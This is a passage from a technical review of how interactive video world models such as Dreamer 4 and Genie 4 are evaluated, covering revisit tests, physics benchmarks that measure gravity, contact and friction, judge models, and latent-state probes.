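One would expect autocompletion from a model that relies too much on the average in the formula above. In recorded play, someone who has just laid three planks in a row usually lays more, so a model that gives too little weight to keyboard input would likely predict that the wall keeps growing. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

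Dreamer 4 drew the inventory, crafting and furnace screens correctly and predicted most mouse movement on them, but the items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. These errors matter when an agent's next step depends on how many iron ingots it has.

### How much the 14 out of 16 is worth

Dreamer 4's developers chose the tasks, ran the test and reported the results. The gap between 14 and 5 successes is too large to attribute to chance on these tasks, but there were only 16 of them. Even if they were a random sample of everything a player might do, 14 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 62% to 98%. The paper also gives only one verdict for each task and model, so it doesn't show how often a model would succeed if it repeated the same task.

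A cooperative human player probably makes the model look better, too. A player who sees a block land in the wrong place can break it and try again, and the finished wall still counts as a success. Players trying to finish a wall also have little reason to look at the ground for ten seconds halfway through.

The bigger limitation is that the paper names only tasks that should succeed. A world model in which every swing of an axe fells a tree would pass the tree-chopping task. Catching this error requires testing actions that should fail. In Minecraft, breaking stone with bare hands yields no cobblestone, and trying to place a block with an empty hand does nothing. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes the broader point that plausibility is easier to fake than the underlying rules, especially when a user does something unexpected.

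The easiest such test is to do nothing. If the player lays three planks and lets go of the controls, the wall should stay three planks long, but a model prone to autocompletion may keep extending it.

For a game, an inspector can also check the model's response to unusual actions against the real game. Minecraft is an ordinary program, so the inspector can save the game world that the starting image came from, log the player's inputs to the model, and replay them in that world. This works only for short stretches near the starting point. The model has to generate any terrain that the first image doesn't show, and once the player reaches that terrain, the real game is no longer a fair comparison.

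Hafner and colleagues also trained a version of Dreamer 4 on 180 hours of robot video. Human operators used it to make an imagined robot pick up objects, flip a bowl, press a ball onto a plate, move a towel and throw a bowl. They report these as examples, without a success count. The dataset contains failed attempts as well as successful ones, which should help, because a model trained only on successes could learn that a closing gripper always comes up holding something. (Whether behaviour inside such a model predicts what a real robot will do is a separate question.)

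### Leaving a place and coming back

A conventional game engine stores the fact that a door is locked, and the door stays locked while the player is elsewhere. In most of the models discussed here, that fact survives only as long as something in the model's memory still carries it. A *revisit test* checks whether it does:

1. Pick a few details that are easy to check, such as the number of windows in a house or an object left on a table.
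2. Turn or walk away until they are out of view, and stay away for a fixed time.
3. Come back and compare the position, identity and condition of each detail with the first view.
4. Repeat with longer absences, and with other actions in between.

When the player first turns a corner, any plausible street is acceptable, because the model has not yet shown what is there. Only when the player sees the same place again is there a right answer, because the second view should be consistent with the first. Starling Lab (2026), describing a hands-on trial of Genie 3, notes that the model never generates areas the user doesn't visit or look at.

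A model should start to fail this test once the player looks away for longer than its memory lasts. Dreamer 4 uses the last 9.6 seconds of frames, so a player who looks away from a house for five seconds may find the same house on looking back. After fifteen seconds, the model will generate a new guess unless something still in view indicates what the old house looked like. Oasis has a memory of 1.6 seconds. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, reported that whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost his location and created a new world. This fits its short memory well, because two seconds of blank sky are enough to remove every frame showing the landscape from memory.

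Google DeepMind has promoted the Genie line for its longer memory. Google DeepMind (2024) said Genie 2 could retain parts of the world that had left the view and render them accurately when they came back. The company also showed sets of videos that start from the same frame and diverge as a human player takes different actions. These videos directly demonstrate a response to changed actions, although the company picked the examples.

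PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) quotes Google on why this is hard for Genie 3. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it generated a minute ago, and do so several times per second as new inputs arrive. At Genie 3's 24 frames per second, a minute is 1,440 frames.

Revisiting a house tests whether the model can reproduce something that should not have changed. *Object permanence*, the continued existence of things that nobody is looking at, can require more. A commuter who walks behind a pillar should come out on the other side a moment later as the same person. The model has to keep the person moving while they are hidden, not just copy the last view from memory, so it could fail this test even if it passes every test with houses.

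### One minute, two minutes or several?

The durations published for the Genie models seem to contradict each other. In August 2025 Google announced that Genie 3 stayed consistent "for a few minutes" (quoted in The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts*, 2025). In October 2026 The Indian Express reported in *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit, which would put Genie 3 at one minute.

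The one minute was most likely a limit on session length. In early 2026 Google let more people try Genie 3 through an experimental tool called Project Genie, which TechSpot described as running in one-minute interactive bursts. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) says that the maximum duration of an experience rose from one minute to roughly two. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge for the two-minute figure and compares it specifically with the trial version of Genie 3.

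If so, The Indian Express described a longer session as longer consistency. This is an inference from second-hand reports, but SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, a Czech summary of the launch, supports it. It says that, according to DeepMind, continuous interaction with Genie 4 lasts only a few minutes. Google claimed about the same for Genie 3, so there is no clear sign that the claimed limit of the model itself has changed.

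Google DeepMind said in 2024 that Genie 2 maintained a consistent world for up to a minute, while The Tech Portal reports that interactions with it last 10 to 20 seconds.

A third duration is the length of the model's memory. According to The Decoder, Genie 3 takes up to a minute of earlier detail into account for each frame, yet its worlds stay consistent for "multiple minutes". Both figures can be true if the user stays in one area, because the model generates a house again each time it comes back into view, and the new frames enter the memory as the old ones drop out. If the user walks away for two minutes, the frames that showed the house are no longer in memory. How long a world stays consistent therefore depends on the user's route, and a single duration means little unless the route is also given.

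The session limit also restricted what outsiders could check. A one-minute session is too short to test a claim about several minutes, or to find out what happens to a place once it has left a one-minute memory. Starling Lab found its scene of the American Dust Bowl spatially coherent "for the first thirty seconds or so", with consistent lighting and plausible buildings. That is an impression of one scene, over a period well within both the session limit and the memory.

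### What Google DeepMind concedes about Genie 4

Google DeepMind introduced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 in a post titled *Genie 4: A new generation of world simulation*. According to SMARTmania, the company calls the model early and experimental and lists these limits:

- Details and object permanence can drift, especially in longer simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves through the scene.
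- Continuous interaction lasts only a few minutes.
- Readable text often appears only if the user's prompt contains it.
- The accuracy of sound generated in real time is still a research problem.

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google counts complex interactions and spatial accuracy among its open problems and shortened the sequences in its demonstrations. Shortened clips are poor evidence about drift because drift takes time to appear.

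Some of these limits are familiar. In 2025, The Tech Portal listed several for Genie 3, including short duration, unreliable text, a narrow range of actions and difficulty modelling several agents at once.

Even the shortened clips contain apparent failures. Popular AI collected several that viewers had reported on the forum Hacker News. In a scene with a dragon, a second castle appears as the camera moves, and a castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds. In a scene set in Hong Kong, a motorcyclist starts without a helmet but is later wearing one, although Google's published prompt asks for a rider without a helmet. Most riders in real footage probably wear helmets, and the scene seems to have drifted towards that norm.

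Popular AI calls these viewer observations, not a controlled audit. They show that such errors occur, and other people can check the same seconds of video, but they don't establish how often the errors occur. The outside evidence on both Genie 3 and Genie 4 is informal in this way, and the claims of consistency over minutes come from the developer. Willison's observation about Oasis is also informal, but anyone could repeat it because Oasis was open to the public.

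### Edits and instructions in words

Genie 4 also lets the user type a sentence while the simulation runs to change the weather, move the camera or add a character. 凤凰网 describes a user's video that begins with a mouse in a suit at a Victorian tea table. The user typed that a porcupine walks past, that the mouse grows wings, and that the mouse flies. All three happened, the mouse landed on a coffee cup, and the scene stayed coherent.

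An inspector could test this by checking after every edit whether the requested change appeared, whether everything else stayed the same, and whether earlier edits were still in place. The number of edits should vary between runs because DeepMind names repeated complex edits as a cause of drift.

A model that is very good at making requested things happen could still respond badly to actions. A sentence like "the mouse flies" specifies an outcome, and the model responds correctly if it shows that outcome. A key press specifies only what the agent does, and the outcome should depend on the situation. For example, if the robot drives at a locked door, the model should show it stopping.

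Genie 4's design makes the two hard to separate. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says the system relies on the company's Gemini models to help keep a simulation coherent. SMARTmania describes one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as a director that watches the generated frames, breaks a goal into steps, checks whether each step succeeded, and revises the plan when the user intervenes. In a robotics demonstration, another Gemini model and Genie 4 together simulate a humanoid robot playing checkers. The Gemini model writes out the steps of the task and passes them to Genie 4 as text captions.

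If the caption given to Genie 4 describes the robot picking up a piece, a video of the robot doing so may only show that Genie 4 followed the caption. It doesn't test whether those finger movements would have lifted the piece. Hafner and colleagues guarded against this problem in Dreamer 4 by preventing the world model from reading the agent's task. DeepMind used Genie 3 to generate warehouses in which SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, had to reach particular objects. Genie 3 similarly had no access to the goal, according to The Tech Portal.

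The director can still be reasonable for films or games, where the user wants the event to happen. For inspection, though, a test of the whole system doesn't isolate the learned dynamics, so an inspector would want to run the same actions with the director switched off, or at least with no goal set.

### Scoring interaction without a human player

Human play is slow, and the results depend on who is playing, so a program can choose the actions instead. While designing Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues had each candidate model generate 1,024 videos of about 20 seconds. A fixed policy, trained to imitate human players, chose the actions as each video unfolded. They cut the videos into 16-frame pieces and computed the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones. The final design scored 57, compared with 306 for the model they started from (lower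 is better).

This score covers far more video than a human player could, and it detects images that degrade late in a rollout. It is a much weaker test of whether the model responds correctly to actions. The score compares clips without using the actions, so a model whose output didn't depend on them could still score well if its videos looked like ordinary play. Each clip also lasts only 0.8 seconds, so the score wouldn't detect a house that changes between two visits ten seconds apart.

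Popular AI instead proposes counting failures over many runs of controlled trials, such as placing an object behind a wall, walking away and returning, or repeating one collision under altered conditions. Some trials of this kind don't need a true video for comparison. If a program turns the camera 90 degrees left and then 90 degrees back in a scene where nothing moves, the last frame should match the first, so the first frame serves as the correct answer. Placing a block and then breaking it should also restore the view.

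A model that ignores its controls would pass this round-trip test because its picture never changes. So the program also has to check partway through that the camera turned or the block appeared.

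## How is the learned physics measured?

A generated world can pass these interaction tests and still get the physics wrong. A ball that the player drops may land in the right place but take twice as long as it should. Researchers look for such errors by comparing the video with a real recording, asking a person or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) to judge it, or tracking an object and measuring its motion.

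Most of the models these benchmarks test start from an image and a text prompt and accept no actions, although the benchmarks call them world models. The results are still relevant to agents because researchers increasingly adapt large video generators into models that respond to a robot's actions, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes.

### Comparison with a recording

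Early physics tests didn't require a model to generate video. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PHYRE used simple 2D scenes of balls and bars, and that Physion used realistic videos but required only a yes-or-no prediction of whether two objects would touch. Physics-IQ, by Motamed and colleagues, instead tests video prediction by scoring how closely a generated video resembles a recording of a real physical experiment.

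In narrower studies, Kang and colleagues trained 2D video models from scratch to see how well they generalise, and the PISA project used 5,000 simulated videos of falling objects. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* that because such studies measure distance from a reference video, they don't show whether a model has learned the law of gravity itself.

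One half of WorldBench also compares generated video with the true video. It has 425 simulated and 44 real videos of scenes such as bouncing balls, dominoes and objects passing behind columns. The model receives the opening frames and generates the rest. A segmentation program then outlines each object, and the score is the area where the generated and true outlines overlap, divided by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1. On the simulated videos, the 7-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-1 averaged 0.45 over the first 33 frames and 0.26 over 121, so scores from clips of different lengths aren't comparable.

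Overlap is also sensitive to timing. Suppose a 10 cm ball is falling at 3 m/s in a 24-frame-per-second video. It moves 12.5 cm per frame, so at that moment a physically perfect fall that starts one frame late doesn't overlap with the reference at all.

A valid prediction can also count as an error because the recording shows only one outcome, as with the monster that could turn left or right. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldPhy*, a benchmark for robot videos, that the same first frame and instruction can lead to several physically plausible motions. They add that a video can closely resemble the reference and still get the contact between gripper and object wrong, since that contact takes up few pixels.

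### Judgement by people and models

A judge can accept any plausible motion and doesn't need a reference, but may reward motion just for being smooth. For example, a ball that falls at a third of the normal acceleration still moves in a straight line, speeds up and lands, so a viewer may take it for slow motion.

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, check each video for continuity, such as whether the ball persists and moves without jumps. All the free-fall videos passed, but when a program measured the falls, the average physics score was 13.88 out of 100. The continuity judgments weren't wrong, but they provided almost no information about the physics.

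Gao and colleagues also had the same model rate physical correctness directly, and compared its ratings with a person's on 917 pairs of videos. The model ordered the two videos as the person did in 43% of pairs, the measuring program did so in 52%, and a second person did so in 57%. A tie counted as agreement only if both sides had one. Because the two people often disagreed, human judgement is a noisy standard for any automatic score.

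People do better at detecting large differences. In a user study for WorldBench, 50 participants rated videos from 1 to 10. Their ratings of motion quality correlated with the overlap score at 0.85.

Chu and colleagues tried to train a better judge. Four annotators with robotics experience marked about 2,000 generated robot videos on seven yes-or-no criteria, and the researchers used most of the 12,000 ratings to finetune a 9-billion-parameter model. On 1,400 held-out ratings, balanced between valid and faulty cases, the trained judge was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

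GPT-6 Astra was only 60% accurate at judging whether an object moved because something really touched it, where guessing would give about 50%. The trained judge's two lowest results were 70% on this criterion and 66% on whether objects were properly supported. Faults like these can last only a few frames and take up a small part of the picture.

### Measuring a falling ball

The alternative is to measure a physical quantity. Suppose an inspector tracks a ball in an imagined rollout and compares its fall with that of a real ball released from rest:

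| Time | Real fall | Fall in the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.31 m | 0.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.23 m | 0.80 m |

The rollout looks plausible, since the ball falls and speeds up, and it is exactly right for the first quarter of a second. The second difference gives the acceleration:

```
a = (x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀) / Δt²

real:     (1.23 − 0.62 + 0) / 0.0625 ≈ 9.8 m/s²
rollout:  (0.80 − 0.62 + 0) / 0.0625 ≈ 2.9 m/s²
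```

This calculation assumes that the inspector knows the scale of the scene. A tracker reports positions in pixels, and the inspector needs an object of known size in the picture to convert them to metres. If the inspector took the ball for a tennis ball (6.7 cm across) but it was a basketball (24 cm), the true distances would be 3.6 times larger than the estimates, and the corrected acceleration would be 10.3 m/s², close to the expected 9.8 m/s². An error in the frame rate matters even more because the time is squared, so a clip that plays at half speed appears to have a quarter of the gravity.

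Some relationships hold at any scale. A ball released from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 in successive equal intervals. The rollout's ball falls 0.31 m and then 0.49 m, a ratio of 1 : 1.6, and changing the length or time scale cannot make that 1 : 3. The test assumes that the ball started from rest, because the same three positions would be correct for a ball thrown downwards at 0.88 m/s on a planet with weak gravity.

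Gao and colleagues score free fall this way, with one measure for whether the speed grows by equal amounts and another for the 1 : 3 : 5 ratio. If the invented ball kept accelerating at 2.9 m/s², it would get full marks on the first and 0.16 on the second, for a total of 58 out of 100. However, the scale-free test can't detect gravity of the wrong strength, because the strength cancels out of both measures. A ball that falls from rest under the Moon's gravity would score 100.

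Tracking errors can also make a model's physics look wrong. If each position in the example is off by up to 1 cm, the acceleration can be off by about 0.6 m/s². If the acceleration is calculated from three neighbouring frames of a 24-frame-per-second video, the same errors could put it off by 23 m/s². Upadhyay and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the whole fall.

### How strong is gravity in generated video?

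The other half of WorldBench measures gravity, friction and viscosity in ordinary units. To know the scale, Upadhyay and colleagues calibrated the camera, put a checkerboard in the background and kept the object moving in a plane parallel to the camera. Their method gave 9.78 ± 0.38 m/s² on real drops, so the measuring error is small compared with what they found in the models. These are the results for scenes that the models had to continue from simulated footage, in m/s²:

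| Model | Dropped object | Thrown object |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1, autoregressive | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Cosmos-1, diffusion | 7.5 ± 3.7 | 6.3 ± 1.6 |
| Cosmos-2, 2 billion | 4.3 ± 5.1 | 13.2 ± 4.3 |
| Cosmos-2, 14 billion | 4.2 ± 6.7 | 2.9 ± 3.0 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 2 billion | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
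| Hunyuan Video | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.6 |
| LTX-2.0 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 2.4 |
| CogVideoX | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 1.6 |

An average acceleration near 9.8 m/s² isn't enough to show that a model has learned gravity. A model that alternated between 5 and 15 m/s² would average 10 and be wrong every time. The measured accelerations have a very large spread, and Upadhyay and colleagues observed different values even between rollouts of the same object on the same path.

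They also conclude that the models perform similarly on real and simulated scenes, but their gravity figures don't support this very well. For the smaller Cosmos-2 model, measured gravity was 8.9 m/s² on real drops and 4.3 on simulated ones. For Cosmos-2.5, it was 4.8 on real drops and 10.5 on simulated ones.

The Cosmos models have an advantage in this test because they receive a short video, while the other models receive a single image, which can't show whether a ball is still or already moving. Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave every model a single image of a ball rendered at a height of 0.5 to 4 metres and timed the generated fall. No model came close to real gravity. In most of them, including Veo 3 and versions of Wan and Cosmos, the average effective gravity was between 0.38 and 2.27 m/s². Stating the ball's height and size in the prompt didn't help.

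Their formula, g = 2h/t², uses only the total time, so it can't distinguish a delayed fall from weak gravity, though these are different errors. If a ball hangs in the air for 0.3 seconds and then falls one metre at the correct acceleration, the formula gives 3.5 m/s².

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested whether the models generate falls in slow motion. They estimated a speed correction for each model from 30 videos and applied it to 45 others. The averages moved closer to 9.8 for several models, but individual falls still varied widely, so slow motion isn't the whole explanation.

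They then put two identical balls in the same picture at different heights. The times until the balls land should satisfy

```
t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂
```

whatever the scale, the frame rate or the strength of gravity. The models also failed this test. In Wan's 14-billion-parameter model and Veo 3, the higher ball fell much less far than the lower one in the same time. A hesitation that both balls share can't explain this, since it would delay them equally.

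Bigger models weren't better. In both the Wan and the Cosmos family, the larger model tended to produce slower falls than the smaller one.

### Which phenomena fail most?

The broadest of the 2026 benchmarks, by Gao and colleagues, has 40 tasks across nine areas, from collisions and pendulums to melting ice, magnets and soap bubbles. Each task supplies a starting image and a prompt, and a program measures a relationship that should hold in the resulting video. Eight models attempted each task four times, producing 1,280 videos.

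The score combines the continuity rating C with the physics score P:

```
S = 0.15 C + 0.85 P    if C ≥ 80
S = 0.15 C             otherwise
```

A perfectly smooth video with no correct physics gets 15 points. Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 (54.89), Cosmos 3 Super (42.46), VBVR-Wan2.2 (37.79), Wan 2.2 (35.66), LingBot-Video (32.25), HunyuanVideo 1.5 (31.97) and CogVideoX 1.5 (18.81).

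| Task | Average of the eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Water finds the same level in connected tubes | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Small and large sandpiles have equal slopes | 85.5 | 99.1 |
| Ball in free fall | 26.6 | 34.5 |
| Head-on collision of equal masses | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Block slides up a rough slope and back down | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Magnetic braking of solid and slotted plates | 14.3 | 36.3 |
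| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | 3.4 | 15.0 |

When the ice releases the stone, the water level should drop slightly. All eight models scored zero for physics on this task, but most of the videos didn't show the experiment in a form the program could measure. Gao and colleagues score a failed measurement as zero and say that such a zero doesn't establish a violation. Failed measurements affect the hardest tasks most, since only 57% of those videos passed the continuity check, compared with 89% on the easiest.

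The models fail more clearly on collisions. Their average physics score for the collision of equal masses was 5.4, excluding the points for continuity. Models tested on WorldBench also had trouble when a ball hit a block at the bottom of a ramp, though they handled the ball rolling down well. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the training data contains many rolling balls but few blocks on ramps.

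Contact was also a weak point in WorldPhy, which tested 13 models on 300 robot tasks. For each task, the model generates a video from a first frame and an instruction, and the trained judge scores the video on six physical criteria and on whether it follows the instruction. Kling 3.0 (6.60 out of 7), MiniMax H3 (6.56) and Seedance 2.0 (6.55) scored highest, and CogVideoX 1.5 scored lowest (1.10). The other models were LongCat-Video, Kairos 3.1, HunyuanVideo 1.5, Cosmos 3, WoW-1 and two versions each of Wan 2.2 and LTX-2.5.

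Of the physical criteria, all 13 models scored lowest on contact and support. In typical faults, an object rises while the gripper closes on empty space, moves before the gripper touches it, or hovers with nothing under it. Twelve of the 13 models scored lower with grippers than with robot hands.

The gap between following instructions and showing valid contact is especially relevant to training a robot in such a model. LTX-2.5 Distilled followed the instruction in 89% of the videos but had valid contact in only 39%, so in many of them the requested event evidently happened without a physical cause. Genie 4's captions raise the same problem. The gap is smaller for the best models, with 99% and 85% for Kling 3.0. But the judge is least accurate on these two physical criteria, so differences of one or two points between the leading models mean little.

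Models also have trouble with material properties. Upadhyay and colleagues tested them on a steel ball falling through glycerine, corn syrup and honey, and derived each liquid's viscosity from the ball's final speed. Honey is about 12 times as viscous as glycerine, yet the models' ranking of the liquids was mostly near chance. They did better on friction. Most could tell rubber from plastic, but they gave the slippery plastic too much friction.

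WorldBench aims to test one concept at a time, and here it doesn't quite manage to. It calculates the friction coefficient from the acceleration a of a block on a ramp with angle θ:

```
μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)
```

This formula uses the real value of g. Suppose a model has the correct friction, μ = 0.30, but a gravity of only 5 m/s². On a 30° ramp, its block accelerates at 1.2 m/s², and the formula gives μ ≈ 0.44. The formula overestimates friction when the model's gravity is too weak, which may explain some of the roughness that Upadhyay and colleagues found in plastic.

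### How the tolerance changes the score

Scores for different phenomena are hard to compare because they depend on how much error researchers decide is acceptable. Gao and colleagues convert most errors e into scores with the formula 1/(1 + |e|/a), where the tolerance a varies by task. For free fall, a is 0.10, so a 10% error on a measure halves its score. For the expansion of freezing water, a is 1.0.

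Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. If a generated video shows no expansion, the error is 0.09, and the formula gives 0.92. The other measure in this task, which checks that the container keeps its width, gives 1. After the continuity bonus, the video would score 96.5 points, more than the 96.2 scored by the best model on this task, MiniMax H3. So a high score on this task doesn't show that a model has learned that ice expands.

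The main measure for the connected tubes is also lenient, since a difference in water level of a tenth of the picture's height would still score 0.91. The models' near-perfect results on this task are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and differences in tolerance may explain part of the gap between "easy" and "hard" phenomena.

Gao and colleagues checked their program on 480 synthetic videos with correct physics, which scored 97.5 on average. This shows that the program recognises correct physics in clean 2D animations, but not that wrong physics scores low or how much tracking noise lowers a realistic video's score. An inspector could test both by adding known errors to the synthetic videos, such as ice that doesn't expand.

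The ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. Cosmos 3 ranked above Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 in the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, but below both in WorldPhy. The two benchmarks may have used different sizes of Cosmos 3. They also measure different things, and a model that simulates pendulums well can still simulate grippers poorly.

### Does a physics score predict usefulness for control?

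Physics scores clearly matter for some tasks. If a robot used the rollout with the falling ball to plan a catch, it would reach for the ball at 0.80 metres after half a second, but the real ball would be 43 cm lower. Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that a system with the Moon's gravity can't be a reliable world model. Upadhyay and colleagues make a similar argument about generating training data for robots.

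Indirect evidence also suggests that image quality is the wrong thing to measure. The survey *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) reports that common visual scores such as the Fréchet video distance correlate only weakly with success at planning and control. It also cites World-in-World, a benchmark in which agents act inside generated worlds. Success there depended far more on how faithfully the model followed actions than on how accurate its pixels were.

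But a model can follow actions faithfully without obeying physical laws, and none of this shows that a model with a higher physics score is better for control. Hou and colleagues hold that in robotics, prediction quality matters only as far as it helps the robot act. By that standard, a total score over 40 phenomena includes many that are irrelevant to a given robot, such as soap bubbles for a robot that works in a warehouse.

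Even a large error can be harmless if it doesn't change which action looks best. If a planner has to choose between pushing a cup towards the edge of a table and pushing it away, it will make the same choice whether the model's gravity is 2.9 or 9.8 m/s², as long as the model predicts that the cup will fall off the edge. The same error matters if the task is to catch the cup, because gravity determines how quickly it falls.

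To test directly whether better physics leads to more successful planning, researchers could run the same planner on the same tasks with several world models whose physics scores are known. No one seems to have done this yet. Chu and colleagues leave using their judge to improve robot control to future work, and Chen and Zhu write that the field has no generally accepted score for physical correctness. Without using physics scores, researchers can run robot policies inside a world model and compare how the policies rank there with how they rank in real trials. For models without a decoder, they can also measure the model's prediction error in latent space when it is shown an impossible event.

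Until someone runs the direct test, it makes sense to ignore the total score and look at the score for the phenomenon a task depends on. A robot that grips things depends on contact and support, where current models are weakest.

A benchmark score is also easy to improve without improving the rest of the model. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for Wan's 5-billion-parameter model on 100 clips of single falling balls, and the model's effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The improvement carried over to pairs of balls and to inclined planes, which the clips didn't contain, so the model learned something more general than the test. But the clips didn't contain grippers either, and the better gravity score alone is no reason to expect the model to predict gripper contact better.

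## What can be read from the latent states without a picture?

A model without a decoder produces no images, so an inspector can't measure how a ball falls on the screen. The inspector can still train a probe to read the ball's height from the latent state, edit that state and see what the model predicts next, or measure the model's prediction error when something impossible happens.

### Reading a position with a probe

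A linear probe for a ball's height computes

```
ŷ = w · z + b
```

where z is the latent state. The world model stays frozen, and the inspector fits only w and b, using states for which a simulator supplies the true height. The probe then has to predict the height in new episodes. If a linear probe fails but a small neural network succeeds, the latent state contains the information in a more tangled form.

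Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel this way and compared it with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a large pretrained image encoder. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values, first for a linear probe and then for a small network:

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Block position, PushT | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Block angle, PushT | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.979 / 0.995 |
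| Cube position, OGBench-Cube | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Gripper, OGBench-Cube | 0.938 / 0.976 | 0.943 / 0.982 |
| Joint velocity, OGBench-Cube | 0.095 / 0.386 | 0.763 / 0.852 |
| Rotation of the arm's tip (yaw), OGBench-Cube | 0.124 / 0.213 | 0.828 / 0.917 |
| Rotation of the cube (yaw), OGBench-Cube | 0.062 / 0.164 | 0.176 / 0.304 |

LeWorldModel's latent state clearly contains positions, but it has little readable information about rotation in the 3D task. The low velocity score is less informative because each embedding comes from a single frame. The predictor receives three frames in this task, so it can get velocity from the differences between their embeddings, which a single-frame probe is not given.

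Correlation can also make a probe look better than it is, because it ignores errors of scale and offset. DINO-WM's linear probe for the arm tip's rotation has a correlation of 0.828, but its squared error is 3.3, higher than the 0.98 of LeWorldModel's nearly useless probe.

None of these probes targets contact, which was the weak point of the video models in the physics benchmarks. The gripper reading comes closest, but a gripper can be closed without holding anything.

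### Controls for probes

A probe can succeed by memorising an episode if neighbouring frames from it appear in both the training and the test data, so the inspector has to split the data by episode or scene. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading out what the latent states already encode. One control is to retrain the probe on arbitrary labels. If it does about as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the world model encodes the answer.

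A third control runs the same classifier on simple image statistics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, did this with IntPhys2, a set of paired videos in which one event is possible and the other breaks a rule such as solidity. They tested how well linear probes could distinguish possible from impossible events in 57 scenes not used to train the probes. Accuracy was 57.9% for probes on the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder and 49.2% for probes on VideoMAE2, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels. Colour and frame-difference statistics gave 50.0%, which is chance.

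V-JEPA 2 has a real but small advantage over the simple statistics. On the clips with unaltered colours, its score fell to 54.8%, against 51.8% for the simple statistics, and the uncertainty interval for that difference includes zero. Its features predicted which of four colour treatments a video had received with 97.7% accuracy.

What a probe can read also depends on the layer. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 on the older IntPhys videos, where a possible and an impossible version differ at a single breakpoint. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, jumped to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined towards the output, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated what the model had computed.

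Joseph and colleagues call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. They tested other tasks to see whether everything becomes readable at that depth. Detecting shuffled frames showed a similar jump, but counting objects and classifying ordinary video clips did not. Speed was readable from the first layers, while direction of motion became readable only at the transition.

The jump doesn't appear in every model. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports probe results of 69.8% at layer 0 of a small VideoMAE encoder and a peak of 70.1% at layer 5. The later layers therefore added almost nothing a probe could use.

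### Why the dynamics may not use what a probe finds

Suppose the maze robot's latent state records the colour of the walls. A probe could read the colour perfectly even if the predictor did not use it. A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the information, but not that the learned dynamics depend on it.

In TwoRoom, the doorway task, even a complete state was not enough for good planning. Linear probes recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.996 from LeWorldModel and 0.824 from DINO-WM, yet DINO-WM planned better.

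A likely cause is that LeWorldModel's planner measures progress by latent distance to the goal. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction doesn't determine these distances. In a small example of the idea behind the proof, the current state is at (0, 0), goal A is at (1, 0) and goal B is at (0, 2), so A is nearer. If the encoder then multiplies the first coordinate by 10, and the predictor divides it by 10 before each prediction and multiplies it by 10 afterwards, every prediction is exactly as good as before. A linear probe also works as well as before once its first weight is divided by 10. But A is now 10 units away, so B, still 2 units away, is nearer.

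Sommer and Schilling then replaced the latent distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps left to the goal. With the same world model and search procedure, success in TwoRoom rose from 84.0% to 100% for goals 25 steps away, and from 13.3% to 73.0% for goals 100 steps away. With their own learned planner, success at 100 steps reached 99.3%. The world model was therefore already good enough to plan with, and most of the failures came from how the planner used it.

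### Editing a latent state

An intervention tests whether the dynamics use the information. To raise the imagined ball by δ metres, the inspector can move the latent state along the probe's own direction:

```
z′ = z + δ w / ‖w‖²
```

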